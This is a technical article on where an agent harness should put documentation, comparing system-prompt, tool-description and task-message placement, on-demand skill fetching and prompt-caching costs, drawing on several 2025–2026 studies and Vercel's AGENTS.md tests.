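In the experiments with changed tools, agents could search for the correct documentation, but those used to the old tools rarely did. A harness can make the search unnecessary by putting the documentation in the prompt. It usually goes in the system prompt with the tool definitions, but this placement is a poor choice for agents with outdated experience.

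### The same text in different places

Xu and colleagues gave agents complete, current documentation in the system prompt, in the tool's description or in the task message. In other runs, they added only an instruction to check the documentation before making changes.

| Added text | Place | Success | First attempts in the old form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | 80% |
| Documentation | System prompt | 54% | 63% |
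| Documentation | Tool description | 55% | 62% |
| Documentation | Task message | 99% | 1% |
| Instruction to check | System prompt | 29% | 96% |
| Instruction to check | Task message | 99% | 2% |

The instruction did more harm than good when it was in the system prompt. Four of the six models succeeded in 13% of runs or fewer. Agents followed the instruction in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones. A likely reason is that following it the first time put the old version's documentation into the conversation, next to a call that had worked. In another part of the study, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent decided against a second search because "I already know the format from the previous search".

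Better placement can't make up for facts missing from the documentation. When the documentation was incomplete, the instruction in the task message made every agent search, but the success rate was only 25%, compared with 23% without the instruction.

These results may not apply to agents that have no earlier habit to override. Xu and colleagues didn't vary the placement for such agents, which rarely failed with complete documentation anyway. The 98% figure also shows that agents follow a system prompt when nothing later in the conversation conflicts with it. Conflicting text seems to matter even for agents with outdated notes. In a new session, success rose from 72% to 89% when the harness put current documentation next to an outdated memory file, even though the memory file was in the system prompt.

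### Information that agents find during a task

Agents can also ignore useful information they come across while working. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions to benchmark tasks where agents would see them. On AppWorld, the solution was available through a command described in the help text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw this description in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, the solution was a file in the working directory, which the model saw in 81% of runs and used in 37%.

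The model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench was 44.5% with no planted solution, 55.9% with the solution in a file, and 76.3% with the solution in the task prompt. The same information therefore added about 11 percentage points in a file and 32 in the prompt. A language model that classified the traces found no run in which an agent rejected the solution as a trap, so suspicion doesn't explain the difference. Most agents either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and carried on.

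Agents do still read some documentation. In one AppWorld trace, the agent lists the solution command among the available apps, then looks up the phone commands it had planned to use. It reads the documentation for those commands and skips the rest. A page that an agent searches for is therefore more likely to influence it than an unexpected correction, such as a renamed field in a tool definition.

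### Position, role and length

Moving text from the system prompt to the task message changes its position, the role of the message that carries it, and its distance from the request. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied position and role separately. They gave 14 open models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families short, conflicting instructions, such as five lines each specifying a different capitalisation for field names, and checked which instruction each model followed.

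When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first in only 23% to 63% of cases. If a harness pastes a new page below an old one in the same message, the model may therefore keep following the old one.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model obeyed a line less often when it came first in the system-level message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. The difference was 6 to 49 points. This supports Claude Code's practice of sending CLAUDE.md as a user message, though the study included no Claude models. Of the two model families, Qwen 3 mostly followed the later message, while gpt-oss usually followed the system-level one.

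Most documentation doesn't contradict the rest of the prompt, and without a conflict the best position is less clear. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules to follow at once in a piece of writing. With all 160, two models did better with the rules in the system prompt, two with them in the user's message, and the fifth showed no difference. The gaps were at most 9 points.

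In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) found that agents did better with guidelines in the system prompt than in the user prompt. Their system writes general guidelines from an agent's trace while the agent works. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research tasks, the agents solved 33% without guidelines, 41% with guidelines in the user prompt and 46% with them in the system prompt. The two placements differ by only eight tasks, so chance could explain the gap. Guidelines that apply to every step may also suit the system prompt better than a fact about one call does.

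Length matters as well as position. In Eliav's test, no model ever followed all the rules once there were 80 of them. The models could still have followed each rule most of the time, because a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of responses. But a model given a long list of rules isn't guaranteed to follow any particular one.

In a second experiment, Eliav asked about facts from an invented reference work. Recall stayed nearly perfect until somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. By this measure, agents have plenty of room for documentation, but in the length-matched controls on web projects, a single irrelevant skill could lower a model's score. Answering a direct question about a text is probably easier than applying the text unprompted during other work.

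### How often agents fail to fetch

Fetching documentation on demand keeps the prompt short, but the agent has to decide to fetch it. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested how this decision changes as a skill library grows. Three open models attempted 82 SkillsBench tasks with the right skills installed and up to 1,000 irrelevant ones added.

| | No irrelevant skills | 1,000 irrelevant skills |
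|---|---|---|
| Share of the right skills that agents opened | 73.6% | 27.4% |
| Runs in which the agent opened no skill | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | 51.6% | 38.6% |
| Average input tokens per run | 485,000 | 1,952,000 |

Agents mostly stopped opening skills and rarely opened wrong ones. Yet when the same models only had to choose skills for a task, not solve it, they picked 73.9% of the right ones from the full library. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81% of the right skills when no irrelevant ones were present and 31% when they were, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The pass rate alone may therefore not show whether a strong agent is still reading its documentation.

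To find the cause, Liu and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. On ten tasks, this raised the share of right skills that the agent opened from 19% to 64%, so the length of the list can't be the main problem. They conclude that plausible descriptions distract the agent. But placeholders also make the readable entries stand out, which may account for part of the improvement.

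In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), the number of audits in which an agent opened a skill ranged from none to all 40 across combinations of model and harness. Codex with GPT-5.5 was the only combination to open one in every audit, and the only one to find many more vulnerabilities with skills than without. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost never opened one, whichever harness it ran in. In *Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark of personal assistants, replacing the complete tool specifications in the system prompt with short descriptions and a way to load the rest substantially lowered both success and consistency.

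An agent that fails to fetch documentation does no worse if it didn't need the text. *mimeo* (2026) tests skills based on experts' public work. When agents had to open the skill themselves, they did so in 5 of 16 runs but covered 97.9% of the expected points, compared with 95.7% when the skill was always in the prompt. Khatri also found no clear difference between a context file and a wiki, on tasks where neither helped much.

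### Vercel's test of its own framework

The best-known comparison of the two modes is Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from January 2026. It tests a coding agent mainly on features of Next.js 16 that were not in the model's training data. Vercel makes Next.js, a framework for building websites, so it has an interest in the result.

| Documentation | Pass rate |
|---|---|
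| None | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

Without an instruction to open the skill, the agent did not open it in 56% of cases. With the instruction, it opened the skill in over 95% of cases, but the wording affected how well it did the work. In one task, the agent wrote a correct page but missed a required change to the project's configuration when it was told to open the skill first. It got both right when told to explore the project first.

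Vercel's index is an 8-kilobyte list of documentation files that the agent still has to open, with an instruction to prefer retrieved information to what it learned in training. The test therefore compares two ways of prompting an agent to fetch documentation, although Vercel calls the result a win for "passive context". The agent nearly always opened the skill when told to, so failure to fetch can't explain most of the gap between 79% and 100%. The test was probably small, too. The published pass rates all match a set of 19 tasks, which would make that gap four tasks.

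Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports a later run with more models, from March 2026, which tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 21 tasks. The average success rate was 64% without AGENTS.md and 88% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5 from 19% to 52%. However, a footnote describes the column of results with AGENTS.md as showing "additional evals that passed" with the documentation. If Vercel added those to the earlier passes, the score with AGENTS.md couldn't be lower than the score without it, and some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the documentation.

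The benefit is still plausible and is consistent with the weak results for context files in general. Vercel chose features the models hadn't seen, while most of the other files described repositories that agents could explore for themselves.

### The price of always-on text

Caching makes text that is always in the prompt cheaper than its length suggests. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of 1.25 times the normal input rate to store text briefly. Each reuse costs 10% of the normal rate for most models, 5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the text stays unchanged and the cache doesn't expire, its cost over a task, in tokens at the normal rate, is

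```
cost = length × (1.25 + reuse rate × (turns − 1))
```

An 8-kilobyte index is about 2,000 tokens. Over 40 turns, it would be billed as 80,000 tokens without caching, 10,300 if reused tokens are billed at 10% of the normal price, and 4,450 if they are billed at 2.5%.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much prompt caching saved on web research tasks with system prompts of 10,000 tokens. Caching cut costs by 79% to 81% for GPT-5.2, 78% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 28% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on which parts of the prompt they cached. In the uncached baseline, they put a unique code at the start of the system prompt, which prevents caching just as a timestamp there would. They didn't measure answer quality.

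Fetching documentation also costs money, because it usually adds a turn in which the model rereads the conversation. If reused tokens are billed at 10% of the normal price, rereading 50,000 tokens costs as much as 5,000 new tokens, about half of what the index costs over 40 turns. Fetching therefore saves money mainly on text that is long or that most tasks don't need.

Editing the start of the prompt is more expensive. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, any change to the tool definitions invalidates the entire cache. In the same example, storing the conversation again would cost 62,500 tokens instead of 5,000. Tools found through Anthropic's tool search do not invalidate the cache. With caching, it is therefore cheaper to put text that may change near the end of the prompt, where agents with outdated experience are also more likely to use it.

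### What a harness can do at each step

At the start of a session, a harness can load short facts that apply to most tasks. Anthropic recommends keeping CLAUDE.md to such facts and moving multi-step procedures into skills. The parcel carrier's date rule is short enough to stay in the tool definition. Next.js now adds a short block to AGENTS.md with a warning that the framework may differ from the model's training data and an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing code. Vercel's tests support this for new features, but there is little evidence that it helps with familiar ones.

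When a request arrives, the harness can choose the documentation for the agent. Liu and colleagues had a model select at most five skills before the agent began. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts from 38.6% to 51.6%, and cut total tokens per run from about 1.97 million to 547,000. The selection took a median of 19 seconds. The main weakness is that the agent can't open a skill the selector left out. On average, the agent could see only 1.78 of the 2.52 skills a task called for.

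The harness can then attach the selected text to the task message. *@skills* (2026) argues for putting a skill that the user names at the end of the prompt, next to the task, but reports no measurements of its own. The direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, whose agents needed 2.9 model calls per task when the documentation was in the task message and 3.7 when the message only told them to look it up. The documentation was correct in both cases, and agents might follow a wrong page in the same position just as readily.

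The harness can prompt the agent to consider new information during the task. When Engländer and colleagues added a message asking the agent to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, use of the planted file rose from 37% to 53% and the pass rate from 55.9% to 60.0%. They sent the message exactly when the solution appeared, and an ordinary harness couldn't time it so well.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, an edit to CLAUDE.md during a session takes effect only when a new session starts or when Claude Code clears or shortens the conversation. A developer who fixes an outdated line mid-task should therefore also tell the agent about the correction in a message.

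Adding a reminder to every request would waste tokens. When the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction to check the documentation raised average input from 3,839 to 5,361 tokens per task, and success was 100% with or without it. A harness could compare the current tool definition with the one in use when the agent made its notes, and add the reminder only if they differ. None of these studies tests that approach, and it would miss a reversed priority scale, which leaves the definition unchanged.
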